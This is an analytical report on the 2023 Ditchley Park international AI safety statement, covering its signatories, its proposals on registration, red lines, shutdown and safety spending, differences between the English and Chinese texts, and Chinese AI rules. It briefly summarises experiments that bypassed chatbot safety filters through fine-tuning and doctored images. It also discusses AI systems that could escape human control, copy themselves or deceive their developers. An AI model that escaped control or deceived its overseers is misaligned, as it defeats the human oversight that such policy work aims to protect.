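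Tallinn's 2024 gifts came after the Ditchley meeting, so they cannot explain what the scientists signed there. They do illustrate how the same few donors pay for the dialogues, for some of the institutes whose staff attend them, and for research on how to run them. People in such a small circle may agree easily and overlook objections that none of them has raised.

### Who signed and who was missing

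More than twenty people attended the Ditchley Park meeting, and Tsinghua AIR reported that only some of them signed the statement, so at least two did not. The organisers have not named them or explained why they did not sign. They may have disagreed with the text or attended as staff, or their employers may have forbidden them to sign.

Almost everything known about attendance comes from the list of signatories. The positions below are those CHAI published in October 2023, shortened where a person had several. The series' web page is less suitable because it shows later jobs. For example, it places Gillian Hadfield at Johns Hopkins University, although she was at the University of Toronto when she signed.

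| Signatory | Post in October 2023 | Place of work |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean, Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, Tsinghua University | China |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Dean, Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University | China |
| Yi Zeng | Professor, Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | China |
| HongJiang Zhang | Chairman, Beijing Academy of AI | China |
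| Stuart Russell | Professor, UC Berkeley; head of CHAI | United States |
| Dawn Song | Professor, UC Berkeley; founder of Oasis Labs | United States |
| Max Tegmark | Professor, MIT; president of the Future of Life Institute | United States |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Assistant professor, MIT | United States |
| Ed Felten | Professor, Princeton University | United States |
| Adam Gleave | Chief executive, FAR.AI | United States |
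| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director of Mila | Canada |
| Roger Grosse | Associate professor, University of Toronto | Canada |
| Gillian Hadfield | Chair in technology and society, University of Toronto | Canada |
| Sana Khareghani | Professor of practice in AI, King's College London | United Kingdom |
| Yang-Hui He | Fellow, London Institute | United Kingdom |
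| Elizabeth Seger | Research scholar, Centre for the Governance of AI | United Kingdom |
| Fynn Heide | Research scholar, Centre for the Governance of AI | United Kingdom |
| Xin Chen | Doctoral student, ETH Zurich | Switzerland |
| Karine Perset | None given | None given |

Perset may have left her post out because she was signing in a personal capacity. The series' web page later described her as acting head of the AI division at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. (It also makes her a professor at MIT, which looks like a line copied from Hadfield-Menell's entry.)

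Only four of the nineteen signatories held posts in mainland China, all at institutions in Beijing, including two at Tsinghua. About as many signatories were from Britain. China was better represented among the conveners, where Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang made up half of the group.

Guest and colleagues had already pointed out that inviting participants from other countries makes a dialogue look less like a contest between the United States and China, but can also make it seem skewed against China, because most countries with leading AI experts are American allies. Of the ten countries that publish the most AI research, India was the only one besides the United States and China that they did not count as a clear American ally. None of the signatories at Ditchley held a post in India, Africa or Latin America, although any rules that came out of the process would affect those places too.

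No signatory listed a position at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta or a large Chinese technology company. Ya-Qin Zhang had left Baidu. Dawn Song had founded a company, Oasis Labs, but it was not a leading AI developer. HongJiang Zhang came closest to holding such a position, since the academy he chaired built large models.

This gap matters because the statement asks leading developers to spend a third of their research money on safety, and nobody who signed it had to find that money. Scientists without that responsibility could speak more freely but had less reason to ask what a company would accept.

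Guest and colleagues offered one possible reason for leaving the companies out, which was to stop technical knowledge from spreading. They suggested that organisers consider admitting only researchers who were not advancing the most capable systems. It is not known whether the Ditchley organisers did this, and they may equally have invited companies that refused. Any such rule had ended by the second round, in Beijing. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed there, and a researcher from Anthropic signed at the third round, in Venice.

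The list showed nobody with a post in the American or Chinese government, which is normal for a track II dialogue. Khareghani had run the British government's Office for AI but had left. However, CHAI printed only one or a few posts for each person and may have missed part-time roles in governments or companies. It did not mention, for instance, that Zeng sat on China's national committee on the governance of AI. It is also harder to separate private from official roles for scientists whose institutes depend on the Chinese state.

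The signatures are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. Guest and colleagues told organisers to look for people who wanted to solve the problem and understood how hard it was, and a group chosen that way will tend to agree that the problem is serious. Some participants did not sign, and anyone who thought the danger was exaggerated may well be among them.

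## What the joint statement said in English and in Chinese

The October 2023 statement is under 500 words long in English. It opens with a one-sentence warning, followed by five paragraphs, on cooperation, risks, domestic regulation, red lines and research. CHAI and Tsinghua AIR both published the full text in English and Chinese. Neither said which version should prevail where they differ, but Tsinghua AIR calls the English the 原文, or original text. The signatories therefore probably agreed on the English wording, which was then translated into Chinese.

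The paragraph on cooperation is the least specific. The signatories said that governments, especially those of the leading AI nations, have a responsibility to prevent worst-case outcomes from malicious or careless actors. They wanted public and private investment in safety, and they wanted safety advances to spread widely. They also asked for an "international coordination process" for advanced AI, without saying who would run it or what powers it would have. A press report quoted in *The actual statement*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, described this as "an international regulatory body", which is a much bigger demand, since a yearly meeting of officials would count as a coordination process.

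### The risks

The signatories described four dangers and were surer of some than of others. They treated misuse as a present problem, because people could easily get round the safety filters on frontier systems and the systems already produced "compelling misinformation". They warned that these systems "may soon be capable enough" to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a "serious risk" that future systems would escape human control altogether, and added that even aligned systems could destabilise existing institutions or take away their power.

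The scientists cited no evidence, which is normal for a short public statement. Evidence that safety filters are weak was easy to find, and Concordia AI summarised two experiments in the newsletter issue that covered the Ditchley meeting. In one, researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara trained open-source models on just 100 malicious examples. After an hour of training on one graphics processor, the models produced harmful content and were still useful for ordinary tasks. In the other, a team led by Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University attacked four commercial chatbots with doctored images. The attacks worked 22% of the time on Google's Bard and 86% of the time on Baidu's ERNIE Bot, and the team also bypassed two of Bard's defences.

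The claim about terrorists is a forecast, and it is vague because "help" could mean anything from explaining a textbook to designing a weapon. Loss of control had even less evidence behind it in 2023. A September 2023 survey of AI agents by Fudan researchers raised the possibility of agents more intelligent than people trying to seize control of the world, but this was also speculation about systems that did not exist.

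The warning about aligned systems differs from the others because the danger it describes requires no malfunction or lawbreaking. The signatories gave no example, but one would be a government that replaced most of its civil servants with obedient AI systems. It would no longer depend on thousands of people being willing to carry out its orders, which would remove a check on its power. Such systems could be registered and audited without crossing any red line. The statement offers almost no remedy for this danger beyond a general call for research on governance.

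The signatories concluded that these dangers, "taken together", mean that AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades. The inference is loose, because neither misinformation nor most terrorist attacks would be existential on their own. The argument depends mainly on loss of control, so a reader who finds that far-fetched has little reason to accept the conclusion. That reader could still accept most of the statement's proposals, because misuse alone would be a good reason to register and audit powerful models.

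### The demands on governments

The main proposal for domestic law was compulsory registration for the creation, sale or use of any model above "a certain capability threshold", including open-source copies and derivatives (altered versions of another model). The signatories wanted to give governments information they lacked about emerging risks. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang also backed registration in "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", which called for governments to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities as well.

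The signatories did not set the threshold or say how to measure it. The duty to register begins when a model is created, but a developer cannot test what the model can do until it exists. A government would therefore have to guess the model's capabilities from something it can measure in advance, such as the amount of computing power the developer plans to use. Read literally, the word "use" would also require every customer of a powerful chatbot to register, although the signatories presumably had companies in mind.

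Monitoring large data centres would help with the first problem. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in very large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so a government that watches these sites has some chance of noticing an unregistered training run. It is much less likely to notice a finished model, which needs far fewer chips to run. The statement does not specify whether governments should monitor power consumption, chip purchases or the work the chips do, the last of which would be by far the most intrusive.

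The signatories also asked governments to track AI incidents. Surprisingly, they did not ask for a law requiring companies to report them, even though the company running a system is usually the first to know that something has gone wrong.

Developers of frontier models would have to accept independent third-party audits of their models' safety and their own information security. Information security matters because anyone who steals a model's files can run it outside the developer's control, however safe the developer's own service is. The signatories did not explain what would make an auditor independent, and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

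Finally, developers would give the authorities comprehensive risk assessments, their policies for managing risk, and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside evaluations and after release. The predictions are the best of these proposals. If a company predicts that its model will fail to write working malware, and an outside tester quickly gets it to do so, the regulator learns that the model is dangerous and that the company does not understand its own product. A risk assessment written after the test would hide the company's lack of understanding. The signatories did not ask for any of this information to be published.

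### The red-line clause

Under the paragraph on red lines, operators must immediately terminate any system that crosses a line, along with all its copies, through "rapid and safe" procedures. Developers should also show regulators that their systems will not cross the lines, both before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. Governments would cooperate to create and preserve the capacity to shut systems down.

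The signatories recommended defining "clear" red lines but did not specify them or settle whether a line would be a capability or an act. If a line were the ability to help design a biological weapon, a laboratory test could be enough to require the shutdown of a model that had never hurt anybody, whereas if it were the act of giving such help, regulators might have to wait for a real attacker before the duty to shut the model down applied. The Beijing list of March 2024 later gave some examples of red lines, such as a system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval", as Silicon UK reported.

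The statement also doesn't specify who declares that a system has crossed a line, although regulators judge the developer's evidence. The developer would often know first and would have the most to lose by saying so. The statement gives the proposed international process no role in disputes between national regulators, for example if a British regulator concluded that an American model had crossed a line and its American counterpart disagreed.

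The hardest gap is over what counts as proof. Tests can show that a model does something dangerous, but they cannot easily show that it never will, because testers try only a small share of the possible instructions and the model may behave differently outside the test. Zhang and Max Tegmark had called modern systems hard to predict in June, yet by signing the statement they asked developers to show what such systems will not do. Probably no developer in 2023 could have met a strict reading of the standard for a frontier model, while good test results would satisfy a lenient one. Only the regulator's judgement would decide which reading applied, so the clause's strength would depend largely on the regulator.

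Two of the conveners took a stricter view than the statement, which asks for evidence of safety during training. In CHAI's press release, Yoshua Bengio called on developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" their systems. Stuart Russell added that developers who cannot provide the evidence "cannot build or deploy their systems", a consequence the statement does not mention.

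There is a good case for putting the burden of proof on developers, who know most about their models and profit from them. A regulator who had to prove danger would always be behind. The obvious objection is that a demand nobody can meet amounts to a ban. Russell's remark suggests he would accept a ban until someone can meet the demand, but it is unclear how many other signatories would.

A shutdown cannot always be both "rapid and safe". If a hospital depends on an AI system to schedule operations, switching it off within a minute could hurt patients. The signatories did not say whether speed or safety should take priority.

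### A model that thousands of people have downloaded

The shutdown duty makes most sense for a model that runs only in its developer's data centres. It works much less well for a model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer.

Suppose a developer tests a model, satisfies its regulator and puts the weights online. Over six months, people download them 10,000 times. Then a researcher trains one copy a little further and finds that it gives a competent plan for making a virus more dangerous. Giving such a plan crosses a red line, so the regulator orders the termination of the system and all its copies.

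The developer can switch off its own service within minutes. It can ask the site that hosts the weights to delete them, which stops new downloads there. Cloud companies can search their servers, if the law allows it and nobody has disguised the files. After that, the regulator has to rely on asking people. If 99% of the 10,000 downloaded copies disappear, 100 remain, and the owner of any one can make another 10,000. The 10,000 figure also leaves out the copies that people passed on to friends and colleagues, which nobody counted.

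Registration would help a little, since the authorities would have a list of people to contact. But people who ignore a shutdown order are likely never to have registered, and some will live in countries outside the scheme.

The drafting is also a problem, because the registration clause covers copies "and derivatives" but the shutdown clause mentions only copies. In the example, an altered version crossed the line, and the original may never have. A company could argue that the shutdown order applies only to the altered version. If regulators accept this, anyone can escape a shutdown by training a model for another hour. If they reject it, a stranger can get a popular model banned by adding something dangerous to it.

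The Shanghai experiment shows that the alteration takes little work. For open weights, a demonstration before release is therefore almost the only part of the clause that can work, and it would have to cover both the model and the versions other people could make from it. If taken seriously, this requirement would stop some developers from publishing their weights. The signatories did not ask for such a restriction or discuss in the statement whether anyone should ever release a model that nobody can withdraw.

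### Research

The last paragraph says what the signatories thought science still had to achieve. Advanced systems must be demonstrably aligned with their designer's intent and with appropriate norms and values, withstand both malicious people and rare failures, and stay under sufficient human control. The signatories said this would take "immense research progress", which implied that the proof they wanted from developers did not yet exist. So they asked for a global network of institutions devoted to AI safety research and governance, and for developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

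### Where the English and the Chinese differ

The Chinese version follows the English closely, paragraph by paragraph. Most of the differences are small, but a few would matter to a lawyer or a minister.

| Subject | English | Chinese | Close translation of the Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | AI "may pose" one | 将对全人类构成 | will pose one to all humanity |
| AI safety | "global public good" | 全球的共同利益 | common interest of the world |
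| Evidence on red lines | "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" | 必须向监管机构证明……以获得监管机构的批准 | must prove to regulators, to obtain their approval |
| Models that need such evidence | "prior to deployment as well as during training for the most advanced models" | 在最前沿的模型训练期间与部署前 | during the training and before the deployment of the most advanced models |
| Alignment | "demonstrably aligned" | 明确地……相对齐 | clearly aligned |
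| What aligned systems might harm | "existing institutions" | 现有的社会机制 | existing social mechanisms |
| What governments should track | "AI incidents" | 人工智能事故 | AI accidents |

The difference over approval changes the meaning most. If a developer submits its evidence and the regulator never replies, under the Chinese wording the developer has no approval and must wait. Under the English wording, it could argue that a regulator who raised no objection was satisfied. The Chinese text describes a licence, while the English could mean a licence or a much lighter requirement. The Chinese also uses 必须 ("must") where the English uses "should", and Russell's "Full stop" is closer to the Chinese.

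The Chinese version is weaker on another point. The English most naturally means that developers should provide evidence before every deployment, and also during training for the most advanced models. In Chinese, "the most advanced" applies to both stages, so developers of less advanced models would not have to provide evidence at either stage. The English is ambiguous, so the translator may simply have chosen the other reading.

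The change from "may" to 将 is more striking but matters less for policy. 将 marks the future and here reads as "will". The translator had an ordinary word for "may", 可能, and used it three times in the same paragraph, for terrorist weapons, loss of control and damage to institutions. So the Chinese signatories signed a firmer sentence than their Western colleagues did, at least on paper. The Chinese sentence drops the hedge "may" but keeps "risk", so it means that the danger will be real, not that people will die out.

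This may have been a choice of style, with 将 matching "in the coming decades". English-speaking journalists made the same change. The reporter quoted in *The actual statement* also wrote that advanced AI "will pose" an existential risk. The reporter could have worked from the Chinese, but careless paraphrase is a simpler explanation.

"Global public good" is a term from economics. A public good is something that people can enjoy without using it up and that nobody can easily keep from others, like clean air. Because every country benefits whether or not it pays, each is tempted to leave the cost to the rest, and too little gets done, which is a reason to share the cost. The Chinese term, 共同利益 ("common interest"), means only that safety is good for everyone, and doesn't imply a temptation to freeload. The Chinese sentence still asks for public and private investment and for the wide sharing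 of results, but it omits the economic argument for them. The literal equivalent of "global public good" is 全球公共产品, which the organisers used for the Venice statement of 2024, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

The remaining differences are minor. "Demonstrably" implies that somebody can check a system's alignment, and 明确地 ("clearly") loses some of that meaning. 事故 suggests an accident, so it describes a deliberate attack using AI less well than "incident" does. "Social mechanisms" is vaguer than "institutions", which suggests parliaments and courts. The Chinese phrase may also have been easier for a scientist in Beijing to sign, though this is speculation. The Chinese is more consistent in using 前沿 for both "frontier" and "advanced" AI, while the English switches between the two terms without explanation.

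The organisers do not seem to have treated the Chinese text as fixed. In the opening sentence of the October 2023 version, the risks are "intolerable". The organisers' web page later carried a different translation of that sentence, in which the risks are "unacceptable", as in the English.

### One word for safety and security

The word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security, an ambiguity no translator could have avoided. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) explains that people use the word for human control over AI, protection against hackers and "content security", the control of a system's output. Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told the magazine that the intended meaning is sometimes unclear in policy documents.

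In the English clause on audits, auditors check "information security and model safety". The Chinese version uses 安全 for both "security" and "safety" (信息安全 and 模型安全), so readers can tell that these are different jobs only from the word before it.

In most of the statement, the context makes the meaning of 安全 clear. The sentences on loss of control, for example, could not be read as concerning censorship. But people quote statements in fragments, and an official in charge of online content could endorse "AI 安全 is the common interest of the world" while thinking of content control. A company asked to spend more on 安全 could count its spending on staff who block political answers.

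Ding is less concerned about this. He thinks work on security can be a building block for dealing with more advanced systems, and gives China's register of algorithms as an example.

### Chinese rules in 2023

China already had versions of several things the signatories wanted. Its registry began with rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what users of an app see next. The rules, translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, took effect on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the work on them. Providers whose algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people had to file details within ten working days of launching a service.

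In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) examined the registry's user manual, which shows what companies must submit. Companies list every data set used in training and its source, declare any use of biometric or other personal information, and upload an assessment of their own security. They apparently do not have to submit code. The public sees far less. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social network, describes a formula that adds three kinds of popularity and multiplies the sum by a rate of interaction, which an outsider could almost have guessed. The officials may not always have understood much more than the public. At one meeting, ByteDance staff had to explain their algorithms to the regulator with metaphors and simplified language.

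In 2023 the Chinese central government applied the same procedure to chatbots and image generators. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force from 15 August, providers of services that could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. They must also uphold "Core Socialist Values". The measures do not apply to companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

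That exemption is the biggest difference from the October 2023 statement. The signatories wanted registration to begin when a developer creates a powerful model, and evidence about red lines during training. In China, a laboratory could train the country's most capable model and use it internally without filing anything under these measures. The exemption makes sense if the danger is what the public might read, but the measures would miss a system that escapes human control before release.

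China's power to stop a service is also narrower. Providers who find illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. In serious cases, regulators can suspend the service. The measures don't require anyone to destroy a model or find its copies.

Observers disagree about how strict the registry was in practice, as Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, explains in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan thinks regulators ran something closer to a licensing system, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. Bit Wise spoke to Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 and found two concurrent procedures. The old filing was largely a formality. Public chatbots also had to go through a harder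 procedure, in which companies gave officials test accounts and adjusted their models, sometimes over several rounds, until the officials were satisfied. By August 2024, 190 models had passed.

If regulators hold back acceptance until they are satisfied, satisfying them differs little in practice from getting their approval, so the translator's stronger wording may have looked unremarkable in Beijing. The signatories' Chinese text also differs slightly from China's own procedure in vocabulary. It calls for 注册 (registration), while China's procedure is 备案 (a filing for the record), which is usually the lighter obligation.

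The officials looked mostly at content. Concordia AI described a draft technical standard of 11 October 2023, a week before the Ditchley meeting, that listed 31 security risks, including content against socialist values, discrimination, and violations of commercial rules and of other people's rights. To pass, a company would have to sample 4,000 items of training data and find at least 96% acceptable, and its model would have to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 test questions. A model could therefore fail 100 questions and still pass, which may be tolerable if the failures are rude or biased answers. A red line on weapons of mass destruction could not allow such failures, since one useful answer to the wrong person might be enough to cause serious harm.

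The closest Chinese match for the signatories' request for evidence during training was in separate rules on ethics reviews. The science ministry and nine other departments completed these rules in October 2023, and they took effect on 1 December. For some AI projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health, the authorities must arrange an independent expert review before development begins. This is earlier than the signatories asked for, though Concordia AI cautioned that the effect would depend on how strictly officials enforced the rules.

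Concordia AI's October 2023 study concluded that China did not yet use any of these tools against frontier risks but could. The study, whose summary is reproduced in the forum post *new report on the state of ai safety in china*, also mentions a draft AI law by Chinese experts that would build on the registry to license riskier uses. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes the same point about the registry and the self-assessments. The forms and legal powers would probably carry over to frontier risks. Expertise is a bigger obstacle, because learning to spot forbidden political content does not teach an office how to test whether a model can deceive its developers.

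Chinese policy documents have since moved closer to the scientists' concerns. In October 2025 China added an article to its Cybersecurity Law promising better risk monitoring, evaluation and oversight of AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework has more on open-source models and catastrophic risks than the first, but judged the science of measuring such risks immature worldwide.

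## The call to spend one third of AI research budgets on safety

The October 2023 statement ends with a call for every leading developer to promise at least a third of its AI research and development (R&D) spending to AI safety, the only figure in the statement. The signatories also asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion".

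The Chinese version is slightly narrower because it calls for companies to spend the money on safety research (安全研究). The English wording could also cover staff who monitor a released model for misuse. Ya-Qin Zhang's comment in CHAI's press release was closer to the English, because he wanted heavy investment in safety "research and engineering".

### What a third amounts to

Suppose a developer spends $9 billion a year on AI research and development, with $6 billion going to computing and $3 billion to salaries and everything else. It would have to spend $3 billion on safety if computing costs count, but only $1 billion if they do not. It could reach the lower figure by moving a third of its researchers to safety while giving them very few chips. The signatories did not say whether they meant to include computing, but "spending" normally covers chips and electricity, and so does the Chinese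 经费 (funds).

A split like this is realistic. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Those figures cover the whole business, but research spending is also mostly on computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

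The cost also depends on where the money comes from. If the company in the example already spends $0.6 billion on safety, it can reach a third by moving $2.4 billion out of other research. If it cuts nothing, it needs $3.6 billion of new money, because the total grows along with the safety budget. Its research spending would then be $12.6 billion, 40% more than before.

It is unclear which total governments should use to calculate the one-third share. Suppose a government spends $3 billion a year on AI research, including $1.2 billion for universities and non-profits. A third of the whole budget is $1 billion, which would use up most of what those institutions receive. A third of the $1.2 billion is only $400 million. The signatories also did not say whether the total includes military research, which could change the amount a lot in the United States or China.

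### Where the figure came from

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the same weeks, also calls on "major tech companies and public funders" to give at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to "ensuring safety and ethical use". Six of its 24 authors signed the October 2023 statement: the four conveners, Dawn Song and Gillian Hadfield. The paper does specify a budget for the government's third to come from, the public funder's own AI research budget, and the Ditchley signatories may well have meant the same thing.

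The paper's category is wider than the statement's because it includes "ethical use". The research problems that Bengio and colleagues list include reducing bias and building in the values of the many populations that AI will affect. A company that spent 5% of its budget on reducing bias could count that towards the paper's third, but might struggle to count it towards the statement's.

The paper came out on Tuesday 24 October, as Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023) reported, four days after the scientists left Ditchley Park and about a week before the organisers published the statement. The bibliography of a later version lists 15 September 2023 as the access date for several web pages, so work on the paper was under way a month before the meeting. This does not prove that the one-third demand was already in the draft, but the most likely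 explanation is that the six brought the figure to Ditchley, since all four people who called the meeting were among the paper's authors.

Neither text contains a calculation for the one-third figure. The signatories gave no reason for it, and the paper's only hint is that the amount would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. But a company that spends a third on safety and the rest on capabilities spends twice as much on capabilities. The two would be equal only if another third went to something else, such as turning models into products. The authors may have had such a three-way split in mind, or they may have wanted a large fraction that people would remember.

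TIME wrote that the paper's recommendations "do not break new ground" and closely matched the most popular policies in a May survey of experts. That explains why so many authors could agree on the list, but not why they chose one third rather than some other share. Stuart Russell told the magazine that governments were by then asking the AI community what to do, and that the paper was an answer.

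Participants in the second dialogue, in Beijing, repeated the figure in March 2024. Two months later, on the day before an intergovernmental AI summit in Seoul, *Science* published a revised version of the paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Trevor Darrell of Berkeley had joined, bringing the number of authors to 25. The revised version kept the one-third figure, tied the money to a longer list of research problems, and suggested that governments offer prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy something that does not yet exist. It also added a reference after the demand, but the cited work, a 2021 paper on unsolved problems in machine-learning safety, is not about budgets.

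Hadfield, who had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023, went a little further than her co-authors, saying in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) that spending a third "should be the minimum". Tsinghua University translated the whole *Science* paper into Chinese. By the Venice round in September 2024, participants in the dialogues were asking for global safety funds worth a significant share of AI research spending, but they did not specify a third.

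### What developers and governments spend now

Anthropic has published the most direct figure from a leading developer, though it measures computing power rather than money. In one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. For research that AI systems were driving, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called these estimates conservative and said that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. The figures also come from a single week, a small sample that the company chose.

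A rough conversion into dollars is possible. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 6% of that went to safety, the amount was about $360 million, against almost $2 billion for a third. Anthropic would have to multiply its safety computing by five or six. (The $5.93 billion includes some internal use that is not research, and the July week falls just outside the period, so the dollar figures could be well off.)

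Anthropic has not made public what share of its total research spending, including salaries, goes to safety. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* noted that the company's prospectus omits how much it has spent on safety research. Anthropic does warn investors in the prospectus that this research competes with model development for chips, money and skilled people.

Other estimates count publications. The *Science* paper states that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety, a figure for the whole field that rests on sources from 2022 and early 2024. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind separately, using a language model to sort the titles of their research outputs into safety and everything else, and estimates how the safety share changes over time. This method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but it could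 greatly overstate how much of a company's research is about safety. Developers have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and reputational reasons to publish safety research, so half of a lab's papers could be about safety even if safety received only a twentieth of its budget.

Government figures are scarcer, and no government appears to publish the safety share of its AI research funding. A comparison that the University of Oxford published with the *Science* paper put the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget in 2024 at $10 million and the Food and Drug Administration's at $6.7 billion. The institute's budget does not measure what American agencies gave to universities and non-profits, which is what the Ditchley signatories asked about.

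### OpenAI's pledge of 2023

In July 2023, before the scientists met, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It planned to use that computing power over four years. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats this pledge as an early example of the commitments that others now propose.

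The words "secured by then" limited the promise. If a company has 100 units of computing power in 2023 and 1,000 a few years later, the 20 units it pledged are 2% of the new total. The third demanded at Ditchley would grow with the research budget. The two figures also cannot be compared directly, because OpenAI's pledge covered only one kind of safety research and the Ditchley demand covered every kind.

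In May 2024, less than a year after announcing the pledge, OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the computing power. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it never received the promised share. OpenAI does not seem to have released figures showing how much the team received.

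Outsiders had no way to check how much AI developers spent on safety, and the audits the Ditchley signatories asked for did not cover developers' budgets.

### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that safety work and capability work are often the same work. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which makes a model both less likely to help a bomb-maker and a better product. A model that copes with unusual situations is also safer and easier to sell. A company could therefore reach the target by relabelling existing work. The developer in the example above, which spends $0.6 billion on safety, could reach one third by reclassifying as safety $2.4 billion of work on reliability and following instructions.

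A public definition of safety research would help, and the research list in *Science* is a start. It includes interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings), honesty, and tests for dangerous capabilities. But it also includes robustness, where much of the overlap lies.

Outside inspection would help more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that could show whether automated research is speeding up capabilities more than safety. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor its figures, including how it allocates computing power. Gan notes that computing power is easy to detect and count, and that a cloud provider can tell training a model from running one, but that safety research is harder to tell from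 capability research. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to read the project plans and talk to the staff.

Inspection therefore works fairly well against a company that cheats, but less well for projects that really do overlap with safety research, because two careful inspectors could disagree about how to count them. Inspectors using a consistent method could still tell whether a company's share was rising or falling, even if nobody agreed on its exact level.

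How much the overlap matters depends on how it affects the pace of AI development, which Gan has modelled. In the model, a developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers, starting at 50%, 5% and 45%. A regulator wants to reduce the chance of a catastrophe while limiting losses to customers and delays to progress. In the cases Gan tested, committing to a constant safety share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. This is a fairly strong defence of a fixed share, but the exception is the problem critics raise. The results come from a scenario built on judgements about risk and are not forecasts.

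Gan's assumptions also allow a rough estimate of how much the one-third rule would slow capability research. In the baseline, capability research proceeds in proportion to the square root of its computing power, so halving the computing power slows it by about 29%. Capability and safety research together get 55% of the total computing power. If a third of that went to safety, capability research's share of the total would fall from 50% to about 37%, and it would run about 14% slower. A company might accept that if its rivals did the same, but it would worry about falling behind if it acted alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to "pay real costs for safety".

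It is also doubtful whether safety research could absorb so much money quickly. The *Science* paper itself says that the field's problems "cannot be addressed by simply using more computing power to train bigger models", and that some may need breakthroughs. If trained people are scarce, a developer that suddenly had to spend $3 billion on safety would be tempted to buy large experiments of little value. This is a reason to phase the money in, and perhaps to set separate targets for staff and computing. The objection is weaker for government spending, which can fund universities to train the researchers the field lacks.

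The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has proposed an alternative to a fixed share. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources into safer research or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. The proposal costs nothing if the danger never appears. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* favours similar triggers for regulation but calls for the research money straight away.

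They had good reason to treat the two differently, because a government can hold a rule in reserve until it is needed, while researchers need years to learn how to make a system safe. In Gan's model, safety research should also take a larger share early on, because knowledge gained early reduces all later risk. A trigger also works only if somebody notices the threshold in time, and Bengio and colleagues warned that current tests can miss a dangerous capability.

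## Beijing, March 2024: a list of red lines

At Ditchley Park the scientists had asked governments to shut down any AI system that crossed a red line, but they had not defined the lines. They proposed five when they met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The text they agreed on was IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its Chinese title, 北京AI安全国际共识, leaves out the phrase "red lines". Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China translates it as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus".

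### Who signed in Beijing

The Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI, hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI at the Aman Summer Palace hotel. Several of the participants had also been brought together in June 2023 by a conference held by the academy, which is state-funded. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), gives the subject as the safe development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans. On the first day the participants compared research agendas and possible regulations, then agreed on the statement.

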